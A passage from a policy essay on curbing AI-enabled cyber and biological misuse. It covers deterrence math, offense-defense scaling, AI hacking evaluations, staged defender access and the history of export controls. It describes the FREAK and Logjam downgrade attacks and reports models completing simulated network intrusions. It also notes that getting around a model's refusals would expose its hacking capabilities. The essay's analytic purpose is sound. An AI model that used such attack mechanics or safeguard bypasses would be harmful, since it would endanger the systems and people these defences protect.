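| Few actors | Nine states | Many states, gangs and individuals | Few so far, possibly more with AI |
| Known address | Usually | Sometimes, often after months | Uncertain, since an outbreak can look natural |
| Something to lose | Yes, for every state that has them | Yes for most states, less for hidden criminals | Yes for states, not for some extremist groups |

In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2016), the political scientist Joseph Nye notes that anyone can write a few lines of malicious code or buy them online. He quotes a US defence official as saying that a missile "comes with a return address" but a computer virus generally does not. Attackers can route their messages through servers in several countries or leave false clues pointing to someone else. Many people blamed Russia for the theft of 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, but in 2015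 the US Justice Department identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American as the culprits. Retaliating against Russia would have punished the wrong party and left the gang free to continue.

Nye also warns against exaggerating this problem. Attackers can deny what they did, but they never know how good the victim's intelligence is. Waltz similarly argued that no state could be sure of getting away with an anonymous nuclear attack. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker who is identified may face sanctions or a criminal charge rather than lose a city.

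Biological weapons meet the conditions for deterrence only partly. A government that released a contagious disease would risk infecting its own people, so it has something to lose even if nobody identifies it as the attacker. But identification can take years. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name its main suspect, a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Some groups also don't care what happens to them afterwards. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which expected the end of the world, tried and failed to cause mass deaths with anthrax in 1993. Two years later it killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway.

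AI also weakens Waltz's argument that unstable governments and small groups will seldom build nuclear weapons because they can't keep a team of experts together for ten years. If a model provides part of that expertise, a group needs fewer experts and less time. It still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which matter much more for a biological weapon than for a cyberattack.

### Why threats of punishment fail

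The earlier model of deterrence left out the ordinary effort of mounting an attack. That effort matters for small groups, so let $E$ be its cost to the attacker. The attack looks worthwhile if

$$pV > E + qC$$

Suppose a group has a chance $p = 0.6$ of winning a prize worth $V = 100$. The attack takes an effort of $E = 10$, and the punishment is $C = 80$, but the group has only a 5% chance of suffering it because nobody is likely to identify the group. The expected gain is 60, while the effort and expected punishment total 14, so the group attacks. Doubling the punishment raises that total to 18, and the group still attacks. To deter it by punishment alone, a government would have to threaten a $C$ of more than 1,000, which is 12.5 times the original.

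Attackers who intend to die have little or nothing to lose from punishment, so threatening it won't deter them even if they are certain to be identified. A state can threaten their families or sponsors instead, but it may not find any, and punishing families would usually be a crime.

That leaves denial and control. Better defences that cut $p$ from 0.6 to 0.08 reduce the expected gain to 8, which is less than the effort alone. Control over who gets the technology raises $E$ instead. If the group had to build the capability from scratch, with an effort of 70, it would also give up. An AI model that anyone can use has the opposite effect, raising $p$ and lowering $E$.

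Nye adds two more ways to discourage attacks: entanglement, where an attacker would also damage an economy it depends on, and strong norms against certain acts. Neither requires the victim to identify the attacker, but both work better on a trading state with a reputation than on a gang. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, which makes the same case as Nye, predicts that denial will do more against non-state actors than against major states, whose intelligence services can keep trying with advanced methods. If AI gives a small group some of that skill and persistence, denial will become less effective against the attackers who are hardest to punish.

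"Superintelligence Strategy", which introduced the idea of mutual sabotage, makes a similar distinction. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence to restrain rival states, but for terrorists they propose nonproliferation, which means keeping chips, model weights and dangerous answers away from them. They compare chips to uranium and say that all nations have an interest in nonproliferation, including rivals that agree on little else.

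### When more effort helps attackers first

Because states have to rely so heavily on denial, it matters whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the answer can change as both sides invest more. In some kinds of conflict, growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

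Garfinkel and Dafoe's simplest example is a wall along a border. If the defender can afford to cover only half of the border, attackers go through the gap, so half a wall is worth much less than half the value of a whole one. In 1940 German forces went around the Maginot Line, France's fortifications along its border with Germany. France had not extended the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

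The same logic applies to flaws in software. The following version is simpler than their own model. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability $x$, independently of the other. Attackers can use only the flaws that they have found and the defender hasn't, which on average number

$$100\,x(1-x)$$

Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find a share $x$ of them. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders miss. If both sides are weak and $x$ is 0.1, attackers have nine usable flaws on average. If better tools raise $x$ to 0.5 for both, attackers have 25. The number falls back to nine when $x$ is 0.9, and to about one when $x$ is 0.99. In War on the Rocks, Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the end of this process, when the defender has found every flaw.

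The advantage may shift to the defender late, because an attacker often needs only one flaw. Even at $x = 0.99$, there is a 63% chance that at least one usable flaw remains. Developers also keep writing new programs with new flaws, and finding a flaw doesn't repair it on millions of machines.

Which side gets better tools first matters even more. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, a side with the better tool finds 90% of them, a side without it finds 10%, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If the defender gets the tool first, attackers are left with one usable flaw. If attackers get it first, they have 81.

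Not every technology follows this pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it may hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. Biology is harder to judge. A software company can send a fix to every customer in a day, but doctors can't do that for human bodies, and a vaccine usually protects against only one disease. Defences that work against many diseases at once, such as clean indoor air, would come closer to covering all the gaps.

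*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance Pt 1* objects to the whole approach, arguing that technologies have no built-in balance between offence and defence. Missile defences, for example, can make war more likely if a rival fears losing its ability to retaliate. This is a fair warning about states, whose behaviour depends on politics, but it matters less for ransomware gangs, because a hospital does not threaten anyone by repairing its software. The essay accepts that speeding up defences is promising in some parts of AI and biotechnology.

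### Measurements of what AI adds to an attack

AI models have quickly become better at hacking simulated networks in UK AISI's tests. In a study published in March 2026, UK AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on the 32-step company network that it later used for Kimi K3. With the same computing budget for each attempt, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest. Increasing the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%, and anyone with enough money can buy that improvement. On a simulated industrial plant network, the newest models completed an average of fewer than 1.5 of seven steps.

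A month later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By July, the two best closed models succeeded at least twice as often.

These networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's because nobody was defending them and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore apply more to small firms with no security staff than to a large bank, but many hospitals, schools and water companies are more like the small firms.

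The evidence on biology is more reassuring but older. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and about half could also use AI models. Over several weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled part of the work needed to make a biological weapon. The trial found no significant benefit from AI. Of the participants who had it, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who did not.

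Those percentages amount to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range around that estimate runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

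Abiri predicts that frontier models will be able to guide groups with modest resources through making a biological weapon. The trial doesn't support that claim for models from mid-2025. It can't settle the question for newer models, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with models from 2026. It also tested novices, so it doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who are fewer but start much closer to success.

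On 10 September 2026, Anthropic published an account of people who had misused Claude, some of them in China, Russia and Iran. The Conversation reports that they used it for hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. Anthropic's account includes five cases of users whose work "could support biological weapons development". Google found that people linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had used its Gemini model for hacking, espionage and disinformation.

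Such reports show that hostile states and criminals try to use commercial models. They can't show how common misuse is, because a company sees only its own customers and reports only those it catches. They also don't prove that a model's help made a difference, since a state intelligence service might have managed without it. One advantage of controlling access is that a company can close accounts, as Anthropic and Google did in these cases. They could do so because the models ran on computers they controlled. A developer that releases a model's weights can't cut off people who run it on their own computers.

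### The adaptation period

If dangerous capabilities are going to spread anyway, a government can try to prepare for them. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the best-known version of this argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that AI could make terrible attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that defences are not ready. But she rejects the conclusion that only permanent control over access can prevent disaster.

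Her reason is that misuse depends on a fixed level of capability, which soon becomes cheap to reach. A model that can help a novice attack a power grid may at first need a world-class data centre, but a couple of years later a good gaming computer may be enough. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

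Real nuclear controls never faced that problem but were still burdensome. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that they involved an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It adds that they could be enforced partly because every bomb depends on enriched uranium. Restricting chips can similarly limit the training of frontier models, but it does little to stop people from running small models that already exist.

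Toner proposes using the adaptation period, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to prepare. While it lasts, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help the operators of power grids and water systems improve their security, and plan for recovery from a large attack. Against biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks sooner and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples and says she isn't an expert in either field.

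*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines the same goal more generally, as reducing the harm from a given level of spread, and presents it as a complement to limits on access. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* goes further and warns that too much emphasis on nonproliferation could weaken American security. It predicts that AI safety will come to resemble fraud prevention, in which banks monitor constantly but never stop all fraud.

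The length of the adaptation period matters a great deal. Suppose operators need nine months to harden their systems and attackers gain the capability after five. The systems are then exposed for four months. If attackers have the capability at once, the exposure lasts nine months. With $h$ for the months of hardening and $b$ for the adaptation period, the exposure is

$$\max(0,\; h - b)$$

A month of delay for attackers and a month saved on hardening are worth the same, until the exposure reaches zero.

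The benefit of delay may be larger than this suggests. If operators harden their systems at an even pace, five-ninths of the systems are already safe when attackers gain the capability. The other four-ninths are exposed, but this share falls to zero over the next four months. If harm is measured as the number of exposed systems multiplied by the time they are exposed, the delay reduces it by about 80%, although it shortens the period of exposure by only 56%.

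However, operators may not use the time. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had secretly used for spying. In April an anonymous group published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, two months after the patch was released, the WannaCry attack used the tool to infect more than 200,000 unpatched computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

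Toner supports some limits on access, such as delaying the release of open models to lengthen the adaptation period. She also supports better tests, which would show earlier what is coming. She concedes that the period may still be too short, because AI may advance too fast or someone may find a way to make models that have already spread much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control or efforts to slow rival states at the frontier, where she thinks chip controls could work.

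She also thinks much of the disagreement is about words. When she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many say they want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can prepare. Open-weight models lag in hacking ability by about four to seven months, which is shorter than that delay. If the defences she wants take longer than half a year to build, her position requires some control over release.

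### Giving defenders the model first

AI companies have begun to create an adaptation period on purpose by letting defenders use a model before everyone else. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access to about a dozen large companies and foundations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It did not sell the model to the public. The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in free use.

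Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% had no fix yet at the time of the announcement. Later that month, Mozilla reported that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. This is good evidence that early access helped at least one capable defender, but it shows less about organisations that are slow to install fixes, as many were in 2017.

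The restrictions were not perfect, as Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had reached the model through a contractor's systems. But openly available models were still behind in July, when the open-weight Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps on the simulated company network, against 22 for Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3's score was close to the 16 averaged by Anthropic's best model from February, though the computing budgets may have differed. Defenders with access to Mythos Preview therefore had at least three months in which attackers could not download a model as good at this task.

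OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely but gave different users different capabilities. On 1 September it classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber risk and limited the full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began offering the model to selected organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI plans to give more defenders a version with looser safeguards through a programme called Daybreak, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

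Astra's scheme gives the public most of the benefits sooner, but its safety depends on the refusals. If someone finds a way around them, the adaptation period ends that day for everyone with an account. Mythos Preview's scheme depended on a short list of users, which is easier to check but leaves more people without the model. OpenAI's version is too recent for anyone to know how much it has helped defenders.

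Supporters of speed can argue from these cases that human defenders can't match the pace of automated attacks, so they need the best AI tools before attackers get them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that export controls can't keep up with a technology that is so easy to copy, and calls for AI systems that detect and contain attacks on their own. On this view, a rule that slows American developers also delays the tools American defenders need.

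This reply is partly right. A longer American lead at the frontier can give defenders more time to adapt, because they would have none if a Chinese company published an equally capable model first. A licensing rule could also do harm if it made defenders wait too. An article in Lawfare warns that an arbitrary review with unknown standards is unlikely to make anyone safer, and that developers may pass it by having good relations with officials. It also points out that rules about public release don't address the dangers of models that companies use internally.

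Defenders need early access to new models, so someone has to keep those models from attackers in the meantime. That does not require fewer rules. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to restrict access this way, but no law requires the next developer to do the same. A developer that releases immediately may win customers from one that waits, so voluntary restraint could weaken just as models become more dangerous. A law could require a limited period of defender-only access before release for models that score above a published threshold in hacking tests. That would be regulation by the definition used here, but it would not delay defenders' access to the best tools.

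In the earlier worked example, repealing a research rule added 0.3 to 1.2 months of lead. As a rough comparison, if the adaptation period grew by that much, the four months of exposure would shrink to between 2.8 and 3.7 months. If deregulation instead led a developer to give everyone the model on the first day, exposure would rise to nine months.

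## Whether selling or releasing a technology helps a state control it

A country that lets its companies sell a technology abroad or publish it gives up some of the control that Anthropic and OpenAI kept over their newest models. Supporters of looser export rules say the country gains a different kind of control in return.

A foreign buyer usually needs spare parts, fuel, repairs or updates, and the supplier's government gains leverage because it can threaten to withhold them. Sales also fund research into the next generation of the technology, and the supplier learns who is buying and often why. If the government blocks a sale, the buyer may turn to a rival supplier that scrutinizes buyers less. The objection to selling is that a sale is hard to reverse. Even Turkel, who supports easier chip sales to allies in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race*, says that technologies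 are "nearly impossible to reclaim once transferred".

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Let $f$ be the share of refused sales that another supplier would make instead, with no conditions attached. Let $g$ be the share of misuse that the original supplier could prevent through its conditions and threats. If it sells to everyone, a share $1-g$ of the possible misuse happens. If it refuses everyone, a share $f$ happens. Selling therefore leads to less misuse if

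$$f + g > 1$$

Suppose other suppliers could replace 90% of the sales ($f = 0.9$) and selling lets the state prevent 30% of the possible misuse ($g = 0.3$). Selling then allows 70% of the misuse, and refusing allows 90%. If other suppliers could replace only 40% of the sales, refusing would be much better, because it would allow only 40% of the misuse. The model leaves out revenue and treats $f$ as fixed, although a rival may respond to a refusal by building a factory.

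### Reactors and bombs

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. The American nuclear monopoly had ended four years earlier, and other countries would soon be able to sell reactors too. The United States supplied research reactors and fuel to dozens of countries and trained their scientists in return for promises of peaceful use.

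India got its research reactor from Canada under a 1956 agreement, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave nobody the right to inspect it. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from that reactor and called the explosion peaceful. After the test, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main supplier countries began to agree on common limits for nuclear exports.

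Taiwan had bought almost the same reactor from Canada. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected to the United States with evidence of weapons work, and Washington made Taiwan shut the reactor down. Taiwan depended on the United States for its defence and for fuel for its nuclear power stations, so it could hardly refuse. India did not depend on the United States in this way, so in the model $g$ was much larger for Taiwan than for India.

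Statistical studies disagree about which of these cases is more typical. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) also links assistance to the spread of weapons, but counts only "sensitive" help: weapon designs, large amounts of bomb material, and plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium.

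In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. He accepts that such programmes provide useful skills, but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more painful, because a country with nuclear power stations needs foreign fuel and parts.

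These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the three scholars counted different things. India's Canadian reactor supports Fuhrmann's finding about nuclear aid, but it produced no electricity, so it is not a case of a power programme leading to a bomb. Fuhrmann's result may also partly reflect the buyers' intentions, since a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to sign agreements. All such studies rest on few cases. Philipp Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored nuclear weapons, of which 17 started a programme and ten obtained weapons.

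The evidence favours selling power reactors under inspection to buyers who depend on the seller, and refusing almost all sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Knowledge of enrichment is especially hard to contain. In the 1970s, A.Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from his job in the Netherlands home to Pakistan, and his network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### Satellites without American parts

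In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed seconds after launch. American companies helped investigate this and other failures, and Congress feared that their advice would also improve China's missiles. In 1998 it passed a law that reclassified commercial communications satellites as munitions, and the stricter licensing began in March 1999.

A congressman who voted for that law now thinks it backfired. He writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that it encouraged foreign manufacturers to build a separate supply chain and advertise satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning not subject to the American arms-export regulations. The label appealed to customers because a single controlled American part could bring a whole foreign satellite under those regulations.

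American manufacturers did lose market share, but sources disagree on how much. Widely quoted figures for their share range from 63% to 83% before 1999 and from 25% to 50% some years later. The figures differ partly because some are based on the number of satellites and others on revenue or exports. Customers ordered only about 20 large communications satellites in a typical year, so one contract could move the share by five percentage points.

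A survey by the US Commerce Department and the Air Force, published in 2007 as *Defense Industrial Base Assessment: U.S. Space Industry*, gives a more direct estimate. Companies said export controls had lost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, and that compliance cost $49 million a year. The companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to blame the controls for contracts they lost on price. The telecommunications crash after 2000 had also cut demand, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger competitors.

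The supply chain was also less separate than advertised. In 2013 the American component maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million for export violations, and controlled American parts turned out to be in the "ITAR-free" satellites of the French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space.

Congress let the president relax the 1999 satellite export rules in January 2013, and the following year most commercial communications satellites moved to the Commerce Department's less strict list. The ban on exporting them to China stayed, so the change mainly helped allied customers, whom the 1999 rules had treated much like potential enemies. The congressman concludes that Congress should not add new chip controls aimed at China. This history supports that conclusion only for controls that also burden allies, as the diffusion rule would have done.

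### Weakened encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the late 1990s, the United States generally let companies export encryption only in weakened form, so that American intelligence agencies could still break it. A common limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997, the student Ian Goldberg found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours by trying possible keys on about 250 computers.

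Foreign customers could get strong encryption from outside the United States. A George Washington University study, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), found 805 foreign products with encryption from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong methods. The United States removed most of its limits on encryption exports in January 2000, but many web servers kept supporting the weak export versions so that old browsers could still connect.

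In 2015 researchers found two flaws, FREAK and Logjam, that let attackers use leftover export-grade encryption against modern browsers. In a FREAK attack, someone who can intercept a connection changes the browser's opening message so that it asks the server for export-grade encryption. The server replies with a weak 512-bit key, and the browser accepts it because of a programming error. The attacker can break that key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing power. Many servers kept the same key for a long time, so an attacker who broke it once could read many users' traffic.

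The Logjam attack targeted a different method of exchanging keys. David Adrian and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), found that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of preparatory calculation on that number, they could break an individual connection in about a minute. That exposed connections to 7% of the million most popular websites. The US government had required this weakness for foreigners, but it now threatened Americans as well.

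The controls probably helped American intelligence agencies for a time, because they slowed the adoption of strong encryption in ordinary software. But by the late 1990s $f$ was high, because anyone could download a foreign product, and $g$ was close to zero, because the seller of a program could not control what the customer encrypted.

Weakened chips don't pose the same danger, because if Nvidia sells a slower chip to China, nobody in the United States has to use it. A law requiring every exported chip to include a tracking or shut-off function would be a closer comparison, because an attacker might find a way to abuse that function.

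### Armed drones

The United States long refused most requests for large armed drones, partly because of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among supplier countries. Members were supposed to refuse by default to export any unmanned aircraft that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Britain got armed Reaper drones, but Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, among others, did not.

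China never joined the agreement, and around 2011, when only a handful of countries had armed drones, it began selling them widely. Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann report in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020) that 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, and that 11 of those countries got them from China.

American restraint therefore seems to have limited the spread of drones only while few other countries were selling them. If the United States had sold drones to all 11 of China's customers, the same 11 countries would have had them, and probably better ones, so this does not show that American sales would have kept the number of owners lower. The refusals still kept the best equipment from some buyers. In 2019 a US government watchdog reported that only one of Iraq's more than ten Chinese CH-4 drones was fit to fly, and Jordan put its own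 CH-4s up for sale that year.

The United States lost a possible say in how buyers used the drones. But it already had that kind of leverage over Saudi Arabia, whose air force flew American jets and depended on American maintenance. When the United States withheld some guided bombs in 2016 because of civilian deaths in Yemen, the bombing continued. Leverage reduces misuse only if the supplier is willing to damage the relationship, and a supplier with larger sales has more to lose by doing so.

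In July 2020 the first Trump administration loosened its export policy for drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour. It soon approved the sale of 18 drones to the United Arab Emirates, in a package with F-35 fighters. The Emirates suspended the talks in December 2021, partly over American conditions. By then Turkey had also become a major supplier, with a drone too small to fall under the agreement's strictest limits.

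### Fewer items, better guarded

Robert Gates made the best case that deregulation can improve control when he was US defence secretary. In a speech to a business group in April 2010, he said the government should spend less effort on routine licences and more on the technologies that mattered. He complained that officials gave the same long review to every "latch, wire, and lug nut" for an F-16 fighter, even when they had already approved the sale of the whole aircraft. He wanted to get rid of the 95% of cases that were easy and concentrate on the other 5%, and to bring together the competing control lists and licensing agencies.

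His argument depends on how well officials can tell in advance which items matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies submit 100 dangerous exports for every few thousand harmless ones. With a long list, hurried officials catch 30 of the 100. With a short list, they can examine each case properly and catch 80% of the dangerous exports on the list. They catch more with the short list if it includes more than 37.5% of the dangerous exports (30 divided by 80). If it includes 70%, they catch 56. A short list can therefore omit many dangerous exports and still let officials catch more.

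The argument fails if exporters can design products to fall just outside the list, as Nvidia did with AI chips. After the United States restricted chip exports by computing power and connection speed in October 2022, Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. A year later, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), the Commerce Department dropped connection speed as a test, added a measure of performance density, and extended the licensing requirement to 43 countries to stop resale through third parties. Each change closed a gap, but together they gave a small agency far more to monitor.

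Gates's programme is only partly deregulation, because he wanted stricter protection for the items that stayed on the list. A government that shortens the list and also cuts its enforcement staff gets neither benefit.

### The diffusion rule and rented chips

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went furthest in restricting sales. Its worldwide licensing scheme exempted 18 allies and set caps for most other countries. A buyer outside those allies could still receive computing power equivalent to about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence. The largest cloud companies could get a general authorisation if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

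Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that when the Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, it said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. Turkel made a similar case. The rule left out some members of the European Union and NATO with no record of passing chips to China, and Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania protested. He feared that such countries would buy weaker chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead.

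In the short run, Huawei could hardly have replaced many of those sales. Townhall says that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei is still struggling to meet demand at home, so it has few chips left to sell to countries like Estonia. But a data centre lasts for years and a customer's software often depends on one type of chip, so it was reasonable to worry that Huawei would replace those sales in the 2030s.

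Withdrawing the rule also left a gap in controls on renting chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips, partly to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office.) The article criticises the government for withdrawing the rule a year and a half before it had a replacement.

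The replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers computing power as well as chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 758 of Nvidia's H200 chips provide. It also has to find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't identify them, the law presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier can resolve the doubt. Companies that already rent out more than that amount of computing power have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

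The government now says its 2023 rules already banned much of this renting. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that providing computing power "would not be subject to" the export regulations. Companies that relied on that guidance have reason to feel misled. Unclear rules also weaken control, because careful companies turn down business that careless ones then take.

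One advantage of renting chips to Chinese customers over selling them is that the supplier can cut off access later. A data centre operator in Malaysia can do this on the day the US government demands it, and will usually want to stay on good terms with the government because it needs more chips. The new rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, where the government could most easily monitor foreign customers and cut them off.

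### The H200 licences

The December 2025 decision on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China was a direct test of the supplier's argument. David Sacks and other officials argued that Chinese companies with access to good American chips would buy fewer from Huawei, which would then have less reason to catch up. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, called the chips "the one thing holding China back in AI". CNA's *US launches review of advanced Nvidia AI chip sales to China* reports both views.

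In January 2026 the export-control office began reviewing applications to sell advanced AI chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would deny them. Sellers had to certify that American customers had enough chips, that the Chinese buyer had adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the product, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). A 25% tariff was meant to give the government a share of the sales revenue.

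Companies asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, or about 26%, according to licensing records that a House committee released on 19 November 2026 (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties, account for 31% of the approved chips.

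Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld. By November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China. Approvals have exceeded exports before. When Congress published $103 billion of licences for suppliers of Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC in 2021, the Commerce Department said companies use only about half of all licences, according to Asia Times' *Huawei, SMIC suppliers net billions in US tech licenses* (2021).

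For most of 2026, the United States sold China few H200s, so it got neither the benefits that Sacks expected nor the harm that McGuire feared. The sales brought in little tariff revenue and created almost no dependence on American chips. Beijing seems to have recognized the danger of dependence. Chinese officials considered limiting imports to companies that also bought Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. By January, Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026). A supplier gains leverage only if the buyer becomes dependent, and a rival government that expects to be cut off one day will try to avoid that.

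The records also suggest that American chips would mostly add to China's supply rather than replace Chinese chips. The 3.4 million chips that companies asked to send are about six times what Huawei shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Applications exaggerate demand, since the same customer can appear under two suppliers (half of Tencent's chips were to come from Nvidia and half from AMD), but even a quarter of the chips requested would exceed Huawei's shipments. If Chinese companies want many more chips than Huawei can make, Huawei would still sell everything it produced, and most H200s would add to China's computing power. In the model, this means $f$ is low for now, which favours refusal.

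It may not stay low, since Huawei's shipments grew by up to 90% in a year. Townhall blames American controls for giving Chinese companies a reason to develop alternatives. The controls probably did speed this up, but China's government wanted its own chip industry well before 2022 and would have kept paying for one without them.

One benefit was that Washington learned from the licence applications which Chinese companies wanted advanced chips and how many they wanted. But it learned this because sellers had to apply. If it had dropped the controls, it might not have known who Nvidia's customers were.

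### Megaspeed

Licences help only if the government acts on what it learns. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major buyer of Nvidia chips and an official Nvidia partner. In 2024, American officials began investigating whether it had passed restricted chips to China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal no-sell list, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*.

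The US government did not put Megaspeed on its blacklist, the Entity List, until 23 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to sell controlled technology to Megaspeed or six related companies, and officials will presume against granting one. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* stresses that nobody has established that chips went to China. Megaspeed denies the allegation, as does Alibaba, which owns one of the six companies and plans to challenge the listing, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*.

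The case partly supports the supplier's argument, because Nvidia had records that the government wanted and stopped selling 17 months before the government acted. It also supports the objection, because if Megaspeed did pass chips on, the listing can stop further deliveries but can't recover those chips.

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Commerce Department approved licences for about six times that median in half a year, so licensing policy could matter more than smuggling if companies used the licences. But Gates's argument applies here too, because a two-year investigation of one large buyer suggests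 that the agency has too few people to enforce the list it already has.

### Chip controls in the defence bill

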